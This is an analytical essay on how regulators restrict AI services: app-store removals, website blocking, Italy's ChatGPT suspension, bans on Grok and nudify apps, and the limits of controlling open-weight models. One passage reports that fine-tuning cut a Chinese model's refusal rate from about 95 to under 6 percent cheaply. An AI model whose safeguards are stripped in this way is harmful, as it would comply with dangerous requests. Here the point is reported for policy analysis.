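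DeepSeek's app was still in both German app stores at the end of January 2026. Christakis and Raj argue that regulatory friction has kept its share of Western markets low, while its downloads worldwide rose by 960 percent in the nine months after its R1 model came out. The German case makes the first claim hard to accept as it stands, because Germans could install the app throughout. Something other than availability must have held them back, such as the regulators' public warnings, bans on government and office devices, or a preference for ChatGPT.

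### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store material on behalf of others and include app stores. Each service must let anyone report content they believe to be illegal. The Act's definition of illegal content includes services offered in breach of EU or national law, so an app can qualify. The person reporting has to explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. The company must then make a timely, careful and objective decision, which may be to leave the content up, and tell that person what it decided.

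The pressure to remove apps comes from Article 6 of the Act. A hosting service is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A report of a pirated film will often pass that test, but a report that an app breaches the GDPR's rules on international transfers probably won't. Apple and Google therefore took little legal risk by refusing.

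Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, objects to the Berlin approach on this ground among others. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarizes the argument that a non-binding notice pushes private companies into judging complicated privacy disputes. Such a notice may also split the EU's single market, because an app could be removed in one country and stay available in another without any authority having issued a decision that a court could review.

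Christakis also argues in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that Berlin chose the wrong breach. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer takes place when a company covered by the GDPR passes personal data to a different company outside the EU. When someone in Berlin types a question into DeepSeek's app, the question goes straight to DeepSeek in China, with no company in between to transfer it. The guidelines give almost exactly this example as a case where the transfer rules do not apply. Christakis thinks DeepSeek still has other duties to Europeans under the GDPR, such as keeping their data secure and having a legal basis for using it.

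Berlin's notice also alleged that DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese processors, separate firms that handle data on its behalf, as Volcano Engine had done with Korean users' questions. Handing data to a separate firm in China could well be a transfer even on the EDPB's test, so Berlin may have been wrong about the first step but right about this one. To decide the case properly, an app store employee would have to settle a point on which specialists disagree, using facts about DeepSeek's suppliers that only DeepSeek has.

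The commissioner defends the notice as a pragmatic way to use several EU laws together against serious privacy breaches. Her office says it set out the legal case in detail, so the stores did not have to build one themselves. That is a fair answer to the criticism that she left the problem to them, but they still have to accept or reject a regulator's legal opinion, which is normally a court's job. Critics of such notices tend to fear that platforms will remove too much to be safe, but in this case the stores removed nothing.

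Christakis would use the Digital Services Act only as a last resort, against companies that have no base in the EU and will not cooperate, and would then rely on Article 9. That article covers formal orders from courts or authorities, which include reasons and which the store or the developer can challenge. It seems the better instrument, but while Article 9 sets out what an order must contain and requires the platform to report its response, the power to issue the order has to come from another law. The GDPR gives regulators strong powers over companies that handle personal data, but a store that merely lists DeepSeek's app does not decide what happens to the data DeepSeek collects. A privacy regulator might therefore need a new power, or a court's help, before it could issue an order the stores had to obey.

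### The American law on TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it did not, it would become illegal for app stores to distribute or update TikTok in the United States and for hosting companies to support it. The government could have punished TikTok directly, because the company had offices, staff and money in the country, but Congress put the duty on its suppliers, which had no reason to risk much for a single customer.

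An app store that broke the law faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who obtained, kept or updated TikTok as a result. TikTok had some 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion, far more than any store could earn from the app.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut itself down in the United States the following evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their American app stores, along with other ByteDance apps such as the video editor CapCut. President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law for the time being, and TikTok was working again for existing users within a day. On 20 January Trump signed an order suspending enforcement for 75 days.

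Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for more than three weeks after the order not to enforce the law. The order left the law in place, and a later government might have tried to collect penalties for the months in between. The stores restored the app on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not be liable. In her letters, which became public that July, she wrote that the Justice Department was permanently giving up any such claims. Some lawyers doubted that a president could waive an act of Congress, but nobody with standing successfully challenged the waiver.

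Trump extended the suspension several times, until TikTok's American business was sold to a new company with mostly American investors on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each received 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, the most the law allowed. ByteDance also licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. Some members of Congress questioned whether that satisfied the law, which barred continuing cooperation on the algorithm, but the administration accepted the deal.

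The law therefore changed who owned the app, but a year late and less completely than its text suggested. Its effect on the stores is clearer. They complied immediately when they faced a real penalty, and kept complying after the president told them they did not have to. Both stores rejected Berlin's notice, which carried no penalty for refusal.

The same statute would probably not cover DeepSeek. The president can add other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let those users see content that others have made. A chatbot that talks to each user separately does not meet the second condition. In early 2025, American agencies barred DeepSeek only from their own devices and networks. Christakis and Raj report that Pentagon staff had used the chatbot for about two days before the department blocked it.

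### What the stores remove without an order

Apple and Google also have their own rules, and could in principle keep dangerous AI apps away from users without any government asking. Apps that make fake nude images of real people are a good test, since both companies' rules forbid them and few people defend them.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, reported on apps that can make fake nudes. Its researchers searched Google's and Apple's stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps they found on AI-generated pictures of women. They counted 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with some in both. Using estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic, the group put the apps' combined downloads at over 705 million and their revenue at about $117 million. The download figure overstates how many people wanted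 fake nudes, because the list included general image generators and face-swapping apps that also have innocent uses. But the stores took a commission on much of the revenue, so they had some financial reason not to scrutinize the apps closely.

Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group contacted it, and Google suspended some others. Both companies could evidently identify the apps once they had a list, which makes their earlier failure to catch them harder to excuse. App review mostly happens when a developer submits a new version. A developer can describe a product as a photo editor, and a reviewer who tries it on a landscape will notice nothing wrong.

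App stores are more patient with larger developers. In the same month, after X's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both apps stayed. Removing X would have cut hundreds of millions of people off from a social network because of one feature, and removing Grok alone would have left that feature available inside X.

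The EU's new ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs should make enforcement through app stores easier. When a store receives a notice about such an app, it can test the app in a minute. The notice is therefore much closer to one about a pirated film than to one about DeepSeek's data transfers, which are harder to check. A store that ignored it could lose its protection from liability.

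### Ways around the stores

Removing an app from a store does not affect the developer's website, as the Garante found with DeepSeek two days after its first questions. A phone's browser can open the same chatbot, and most phones let the user save a web page to the home screen, where it looks much like an app. The developer loses some convenience and visibility, and perhaps the ability to send notifications. Subscriptions can move to the website, where the store takes no commission. This is a smaller loss for an AI developer, whose product is mostly a text box, than for a maker of games. In the earlier formula, q may be quite low for an AI company that loses only its place in the stores. It was higher for TikTok because the American law also covered hosting.

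Removal also leaves the app on phones that already have it. More than a million existing users kept access during the Korean suspension, and an app that depends on the developer's servers can work for months without an update.

Android users can also install an app from a file on the developer's site, after clicking through some warnings. Google announced in August 2025 that phones with its software would start to accept apps only from developers who had confirmed their identity with the company, beginning with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. It later promised experienced users a way around this requirement. The identity check would give Google some control over apps it does not distribute, and governments would have a reason to ask it to use that control.

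EU law limits Apple's control over which apps people can install on iPhones. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to let users install apps and app stores from other companies. Apple has had to allow rival stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024, and Japan introduced a similar rule at the end of 2025. Apple challenged its gatekeeper status in court and lost in July 2026, as Mel (2026) reported in *Apple scheitert vor EU-Gericht*.

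Apple still checks every iPhone app in the EU for malware and fraud, but it does not apply its content rules to apps from rival stores. In February 2025 a rival store called AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography, which Apple bans from its own store. Apple complained publicly that the Commission had required it to allow an app it did not approve of. A developer that Apple had removed for breaking an AI rule could also turn to a rival store. A regulator can send Article 16 notices to these stores, since they are also hosting services, but it would have to find and persuade each one separately. Some have little money for a court to seize. The EU had good competition reasons for opening iPhones to rival stores, but doing so also made Apple a less complete gatekeeper for every other purpose.

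Removing an app from app stores also does not stop a business in Munich from building the underlying model into its own product through an API or a cloud host. If the host keeps the data in Europe, that may settle a privacy regulator's complaint. It does not address a regulator's concern about how the model responds to dangerous requests, because the model behaves much the same in any app. Christakis notes that American government tests on copies of DeepSeek's models running outside its own service found them far easier to talk into complying with harmful requests than leading American models.

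## Blocking websites and API access

DeepSeek's website kept working in Italy after its app disappeared from app stores. To stop that kind of access, a government has to act through internet providers, the developer, cloud platforms that resell the model, or payment companies.

### Where a government can cut a service off

Internet providers are usually the easiest companies for a government to command, because they hold national licences. To open a website, a phone first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, which the provider normally runs. The provider can refuse to give out a banned site's address, or refuse to carry any traffic to it. The first method is easy to get around, and the second can also cut off unrelated sites that share the address. Neither stops people who connect through another country, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic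 and relays it through a server elsewhere. Provider blocks also have little effect on products that use a model through an API. If an accounting program used in Milan runs on a server in Frankfurt, its requests to the model never pass through an Italian provider.

Some countries leave blocking decisions to a judge. Ofcom explained in January 2026 that a UK court may order a block only where it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

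Geoblocking, a company's own refusal to serve users who appear to be in a given country, can be more thorough than blocking at the network level. The developer sees the account as well as the connection, so it can check phone numbers and bank cards, and it can apply the same rule to its API. But a developer will geoblock for a government only if it has some reason to cooperate.

Cloud platforms know who their customers are because they sign contracts with them and bill them. A platform can withdraw a model from customers in one country, and it is usually subject to that country's courts. Withdrawing the model cuts off businesses that rent it from the platform, but it doesn't affect access through the developer's own website.

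Banks and card networks can stop a developer from collecting subscriptions and API fees, though not from offering a free service. The threat can work quickly on a business that depends on card payments. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after reports of child abuse videos there, and within days the site took down the millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded, both without a government order.

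### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The Garante, the first Western government body to stop a major chatbot, acted directly against the company rather than through any of these intermediaries. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that on 20 March 2023 the regulator received a report of a data breach at OpenAI that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. On 31 March the regulator ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop handling Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, and did not check ChatGPT users' ages.

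OpenAI then took ChatGPT off the Italian market itself, as ThePrint reported, and refunded Italians who had subscribed in March. Its executives met the regulator, the Garante, on 5 April. On 6 and 7 April they wrote to offer cooperation and ask for an end to the suspension, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). That order listed what the company had to do, and the Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) set 30 April as the deadline. Italians got the service back on 28 April, after four weeks.

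Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI published an explanation of how it collects and uses training data. OpenAI also gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands* (2023) quotes the regulator's statement that OpenAI had made it easier for users and non-users to exercise their rights. The company said it could not yet correct false statements that the model made about people, so it offered to delete the information.

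None of this required OpenAI to retrain the model. The regulator left the hardest question, whether the training had been lawful, to the investigation that led to the €15 million fine, which was later annulled.

OpenAI had no office in the EU in March 2023, so the Garante would have struggled to collect a fine, yet the company gave way within days. The Italian market can explain only part of that, because every EU privacy regulator applies the same law, and the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the suspension began. Settling with the Garante was therefore also a way to avoid similar orders in France and Spain.

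### What Italian programmers did during the suspension

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Because the suspension began suddenly and only in Italy, they could compare the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain, using four working days before the ban and four after it. Their main measure was whether a user did any productive work on public projects on a given day.

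The economists found no significant overall effect on output. On an average day about 23 percent of users were active, and the ban changed that figure by less than one percentage point. People with newer accounts, whom the economists treated as less experienced, became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of recording any output rose by about 2 percentage points, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Experienced users became a little less likely to close reported problems in code. One possible reason for the difference is that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers from ChatGPT that they could not recognise.

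An earlier version of the work, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much more dramatic result, a fall of about half in Italian developers' output in the first two working days of the ban. That figure was based on about 8,000 users and counted only software releases, which are rare. On a normal day 2.4 percent of the users with a listed employer or other organisation published one, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Total activity did not change significantly, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect. The 2024 version replaced this one, so the halving is a poor guide to the ban's effect on Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, estimated that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week. These results suggest that the effect was small, or at least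 sensitive to how economists measure programming.

In both versions, the economists also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the ban. On the first working day, searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher on Google's index of search interest than the economists estimated they would have been without the ban, based on data from other EU countries. Over the week, they were about 21 points higher on average. Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, has unlisted entry points that are harder to block. Use of these rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed.

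They had no daily figures for VPN use, and searches for VPNs show only interest. They also point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so people probably used them mostly at home. The ban never covered GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so Italian programmers could still use that technology at work.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

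Four weeks is too short to show whether people keep up such habits. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) studies longer restrictions in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. At first, users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. China also restricted access itself.

The researchers estimated ChatGPT use from the wording of scientific papers. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then applied the classifier to preprints in biology, medicine, computing, physics and related fields. Preprints are papers that scientists post online before journals accept them.

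By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China, compared with 11 percent from countries with legal access. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's launch, preprints whose authors all lacked legal access were more likely to show signs of ChatGPT use, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in the other fields. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot. The gap had opened before the end of August 2023, when Baidu's Ernie Bot became the first major legal alternative for the public in China.

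The classifier wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, though the rate was no higher in countries without access. A more serious problem is that Chinese scientists may want help with English more than Americans do, so they might have used ChatGPT even more without the restrictions. To check this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found no sign that restrictions reduced use. But scientists in Seoul and Shanghai may still face different pressure to publish in English, so this comparison does not show how much use the restrictions prevented. The study also leaves out scientists who used ChatGPT for something other than writing abstracts.

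The result convincingly supports a narrower claim, that the restrictions came nowhere near ending use among people with a strong reason to want the service. The researchers describe a trade in accounts and intermediary services that developed soon after the launch. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding such workarounds, and the checks in 2023 were looser than later ones.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

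Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because users were making sexualised pictures of real people with it. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, called such images a serious violation of human rights, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had already demanded safeguards, and X had replied on 7 and 9 January by pointing mainly to its tools for reporting abuse. The regulator considered this insufficient because it did not address the risks in Grok's design, according to Bernama, the national news agency. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

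On 14 January X announced that the account of xAI's Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user in any country. X would also geoblock the creation of such images where they are illegal, DW reported. The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that the new limits did not yet seem to be working.

Indonesia and Malaysia's blocks on Grok were not working very well. On 19 January, eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reported that people in both countries were still using the chatbot through VPNs or alternative DNS servers.

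Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on 1 February in return for a written commitment. According to ANTARA News, its ministry described this as "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and kept the option of blocking Grok again.

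Malaysia's block had lasted 12 days and Indonesia's about three weeks. X was under pressure from many directions, so these blocks alone don't show that a medium-sized market can force an American developer to change its product. California announced an investigation on the day X changed its rules, according to PBS, and Ofcom was investigating too. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia brings xAI much revenue, so the threat of losing either market was probably the smallest of these pressures.

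The blocks let two governments act within days, while larger authorities were still opening investigations. They also gave X a reason to answer regulators it might otherwise have neglected. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) saw governments more widely becoming less willing to let companies release a product first and fix it later. The blocks worked for a demand that cost little to meet and that other countries shared. Indonesia also blocked the discussion site Reddit for 11 years, until the site met the ministry's requirements in July 2026 (ANTARA News, *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance*, 2026). A company can evidently forgo a market of 280 million people for a long time if the users there bring in little money.

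The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November 2026, arguing that they had launched Grok without safeguards. Malaysia had also complained about the chatbot's design. If the states win, a judge can enforce the ruling against companies with staff and money in the United States, which neither Asian regulator could do.

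### ClothOff: nothing to negotiate

ClothOff, a website that turns uploaded photographs of people into fake nudes, is run by AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation in August 2025 and on 1 October ordered the company to stop handling Italian users' data immediately (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). The regulator had found no age limits, no check that the people pictured had consented, and no label marking the results as artificial, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

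The order against ClothOff, which the Garante (2026) was still describing as a provisional limitation in July 2026, has the same legal form as the one against ChatGPT. But OpenAI had a large lawful business to protect and could satisfy the regulator with notices and forms. ClothOff sells the thing the regulator objects to, so complying would cost it about as much as leaving Italy. If nobody can collect a fine from it, it earns more by ignoring the order than by obeying it, as long as a block leaves it any Italian customers.

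An authority would have to cut off the site and its income without the operator's help. Internet providers can block the site's address, but a small service can move to a new one in hours. Payments are a more promising target, though operators can disguise them. The Guardian reported in February 2024 that payments to ClothOff led to a company registered in London that claimed to sell products for architects. A bank can close such an account once someone identifies it, but someone then has to find the next one.

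### China keeps foreign services out

No government has gone further than China in making access conditional. Article 17 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, requires a security assessment and filing before launch.

These rules extend to how a developer trains its model. Under a technical standard of February 2024, developers should sample their training text and drop any source in which more than 5 percent is illegal or harmful. The finished model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that the developer has marked as off limits, many of them political.

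Under Article 20, if a foreign service breaks Chinese law or the measures, the Cyberspace Administration notifies other authorities, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. China can block services more thoroughly than Indonesia because the state owns the main internet providers and already filters traffic at the country's borders. It also acted early against resellers. In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told large Chinese technology companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public.

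American companies also restrict access from China. OpenAI and Google do not offer their chatbots on the mainland, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries more strictly after it continued to see requests from China, as Bao and colleagues note. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service, from data centres outside the mainland. In September 2025 Anthropic, citing security, barred companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they are located.

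As a result, Article 20 has had little chance to change foreign models. The large American developers have not retrained a model to pass the Chinese assessment. Foreign companies selling devices in China have turned to Chinese AI suppliers instead. Samsung replaced Google's Gemini with Baidu's Ernie in the Chinese version of its Galaxy S24 phone, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones there. Chinese rules have kept American models out of the country while shaping Chinese models, which now have many users abroad.

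A government that wants to control what its residents read can count a block as a success, at least among people who don't look for a way around it, but a government that wants safer foreign models would gain nothing from it.

### How much profit a block removes

Studies of usage are a poor guide to q in the earlier formula, the share of profit the developer loses to a block, because people who get around the block may bring in no money. A scientist who reaches a free chatbot through an intermediary uses the developer's computing power, and a customer willing to pay may not have a card the developer accepts.

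For consumers, q is probably higher than the figures on circumvention suggest, but still well below one. Keen users find a way back within days. Casual users have less reason to try, especially if a legal rival is easy to reach, though neither study measured casual users. A block by providers also applies at home, where people control their own devices.

Businesses are easier to cut off if the order names the right companies. A bank in Jakarta cannot run its customer service on an illegal connection without its auditors noticing, and inspectors can read its supplier's invoices. But the Italian order covered only ChatGPT, and programmers could still use their coding assistant. If an order blocks the website but not access through cloud platforms and downstream companies, the developer may lose almost none of its business income.

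Suppose a developer makes a profit of 20 million euros a year in a country, 5 million from consumers and 15 million from businesses. Blocking its website might remove 60 percent of the consumer profit, or 3 million, which makes q 0.15. The developer would not spend 6 million on compliance to avoid that loss if no regulator could collect a fine from it. If the government also orders cloud platforms and local firms to drop the model, and this removes 80 percent of the business profit, the developer loses another 12 million and q rises to 0.75. Complying would then cost 6 million, compared with 15 million in lost profit. These numbers are invented, but restrictions on business use would probably remove more profit than website blocking for any developer that earns most of its money from companies.

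## Open-weight models and the limits of controlling sales

Removing an app or blocking a website works because someone has to keep supplying the service. A developer supplies an open-weight model only once, and may earn nothing from the people who run it and know nothing about them. To influence how people use such a model, a government has to act through another company that still sells a product or service.

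### What happens after a developer publishes weights

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face, an American company that runs the most popular website for sharing open models. A programmer in Lyon downloads the files. She pays nothing and usually needs no account, so the developer has made no sale and does not know she has the model. EU law still covers the upload, because placing a model on the market includes giving it away, and the developer counts as the model's provider. The developer can delete the files from its own page or attach stricter terms to the next version, but it cannot alter the copy in Lyon and can rarely revoke her permission to use it. The Apache licence, for example, which covers many of Alibaba's Qwen models, is expressly irrevocable.

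Developers have much more control over models whose weights they keep private. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed an American export order by switching off two models worldwide in one evening. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from that order and argues that developers lose this kind of control once they publish the weights.

Anyone who has a model's files can republish them. Enthusiasts post converted versions that run on smaller machines, and Alibaba runs a Chinese repository, ModelScope, that holds many of the same models. Commercial hosts follow quickly. Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud platforms within about ten days of its release in January 2025. Customers pay the platform to run the model, but the developer need not receive any of that money. The platform is responsible for its own service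 under privacy and contract law. For the model itself, the AI Act still places the obligations on the developer, because its importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems. A developer that regretted releasing a model would usually have no right to make the platform stop offering it. The platform could drop the model at once, though, and a government could press it to do so.

Users can also change the model without the developer's help, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on new data. Most people who do this sell nothing. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Some adaptations undo the developer's safety work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report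 describes tests in which the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was cut from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. Zhipu could do nothing about such a change, and the person who makes it may be anonymous.

An adapted model can then be sold under a new name. The American company Anysphere sells a model called Composer 2 inside its coding tool, Cursor. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but this became public only after an outside programmer identified the underlying model. Cursor's customers buy from Anysphere and can complain to it, and a regulator that knew only the product's name would find Anysphere but have no reason to think of Moonshot.

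Some businesses build open-weight models into products that have little to do with AI. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models, running on servers in the United States, to answer guests and hosts. Airbnb is responsible for what the assistant tells them. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, has no way to withdraw the model. Airbnb could remove it, but that would take work. The food delivery company DoorDash told a congressional investigation that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

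### The AI Act's exemption for open models

Under the AI Act, a provider that releases its model as open source does not have to document the model for regulators or give information to downstream companies. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, charge nothing for the model, and license anyone to use, change and pass it on. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines on these models, notes that the final version gives more detail on what counts as charging. The final version also lets a licence restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. But the guidelines do not accept a licence that limits a model to research or requires the largest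 companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require such permission, so Llama does not qualify even though Meta calls it open source.

The lawmakers reasoned that open release already makes a model fairly transparent. This holds for the model's design, which anyone can inspect, but is weaker for safety, because the weights do not show which dangers the developer tested for or what it found.

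The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when the developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties fit an open-weight release badly. Unlike a company that runs its own model, a developer that has published the weights cannot tighten the safeguards on copies already downloaded. It can only release a safer version and hope that people switch to it, so the duties have most of their effect before publication. The AI Office can order a provider to recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model does not know who has it.

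According to Orrick, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission does not require their developers to retrain them if that isn't feasible. DeepSeek's R1 is one of these models.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

The Commission's rule of thumb is that a modifier becomes a provider if the change takes a third of the computing that went into the original model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, explains that the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If nobody outside the developer knows how much computing the original took, the modifier uses a third of the Act's thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk.

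Very little ordinary fine-tuning comes close. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token, a word or piece of a word. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 used 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations,

so the threshold for modifying Kimi K2 is about 10²⁴. A company that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens, as much text as several thousand novels, would use about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. It would need to do roughly 5,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

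Composer 2 is a rare case of a modification above the threshold. An Anysphere executive said publicly in March 2026 that about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model came from the base. If so, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, or about nine times the threshold. Anysphere would be the provider of a new model where it sells Composer 2 in the EU, but its duties would cover only its own modification. CMS describes these duties as adding the new data sources and methods to the original developer's documentation. Only Moonshot could document what went into the base.

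The threshold seems sensible because it spares thousands of small firms from paperwork about models they barely changed, but it is a poor measure of danger. The change that made Zhipu's model refuse fewer requests cost about as much as a good laptop, and surely used far less than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Because the computing threshold is only indicative, the Commission could use its broader test and argue that removing safeguards raises systemic risk. A hobbyist who posts the altered weights under a false name could ignore that argument, though a company with an office in Milan would have to take it seriously.

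### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can also try to avoid the EU's rules by forbidding Europeans to use its model. If the exclusion is clear, the legal duties for the model pass to whichever downstream company brings it into the EU, such as the Singapore firm in the earlier example.

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has written a clear exclusion of this kind into the licences of several models in its Hunyuan family. Users may not run or distribute the models, or use their output, in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta's exclusion for some of its Llama models is narrower. Europeans may still use products that others have built on them, so an American firm can put one of these models into an app and sell the app in Paris with Meta's permission. Under the guidelines, an exclusion should cover integration into systems meant for the EU, so Meta probably remains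 the provider for that app.

If an advertising agency in Brussels built a Hunyuan model into a tool for its clients, it would breach Tencent's licence and owe the AI Office documents that it could not supply, so its lawyers would tell it to choose another model.

The rule solves part of the problem that Clearview's unpaid fines exposed, because it moves the duty from a company that the EU may be unable to fine to one that it can easily fine. In the earlier formula, p is close to one for an agency in Brussels. But the developer has no reason to test anything, so the rule keeps the model out of European products without making it safer.

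A licence that excludes the EU also does not block downloads there. Unless the developer or the host blocks European connections, a student in Warsaw can download the same files as a student in Jakarta, and nobody will check. The student in Warsaw is not a provider, because she is not offering anything on the market. A developer that knew of thousands of such downloads might struggle to persuade a court that it had really excluded the EU, but no court has yet had to decide this question.

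### How far Chinese models have spread

The most detailed account of who uses these models comes from two committees of the US House of Representatives that want fewer people to use them. On 20 November 2026 the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on open-weight models from China. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an inquiry into the models' origins and training, possible copying from American models, and how companies acquire them. The committees began with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff, and the committees also held classified briefings.

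The committees' first finding is that American businesses already use the models widely but that this use is hard to track. Airbnb's assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, and another of its models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so figures on spending or imports would not capture this use. The committees wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

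The committees also found that firms choose these Chinese models for their price, flexibility and performance. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees looked at, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen had conceded that the models had these advantages in a July letter, which the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes. The other findings concern copying from American models, a Chinese state strategy to make other countries dependent, and growing security risks.

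The committees reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on the leading repository. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), an independent study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, put the Chinese share of recent downloads at about 17 percent, slightly ahead of the American share. The Chinese share may have more than doubled since, or the two sources may have counted different things. The 61 percent share on OpenRouter probably overstates Chinese models' share of business use as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around on price.

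Download counts don't show how many people use a model. One company can download a model a thousand times because its software fetches a fresh copy whenever a server starts, while another can download it once and serve millions of people. Downloads measure interest among programmers reasonably well, but a regulator could not use them to find the companies it needs to supervise.

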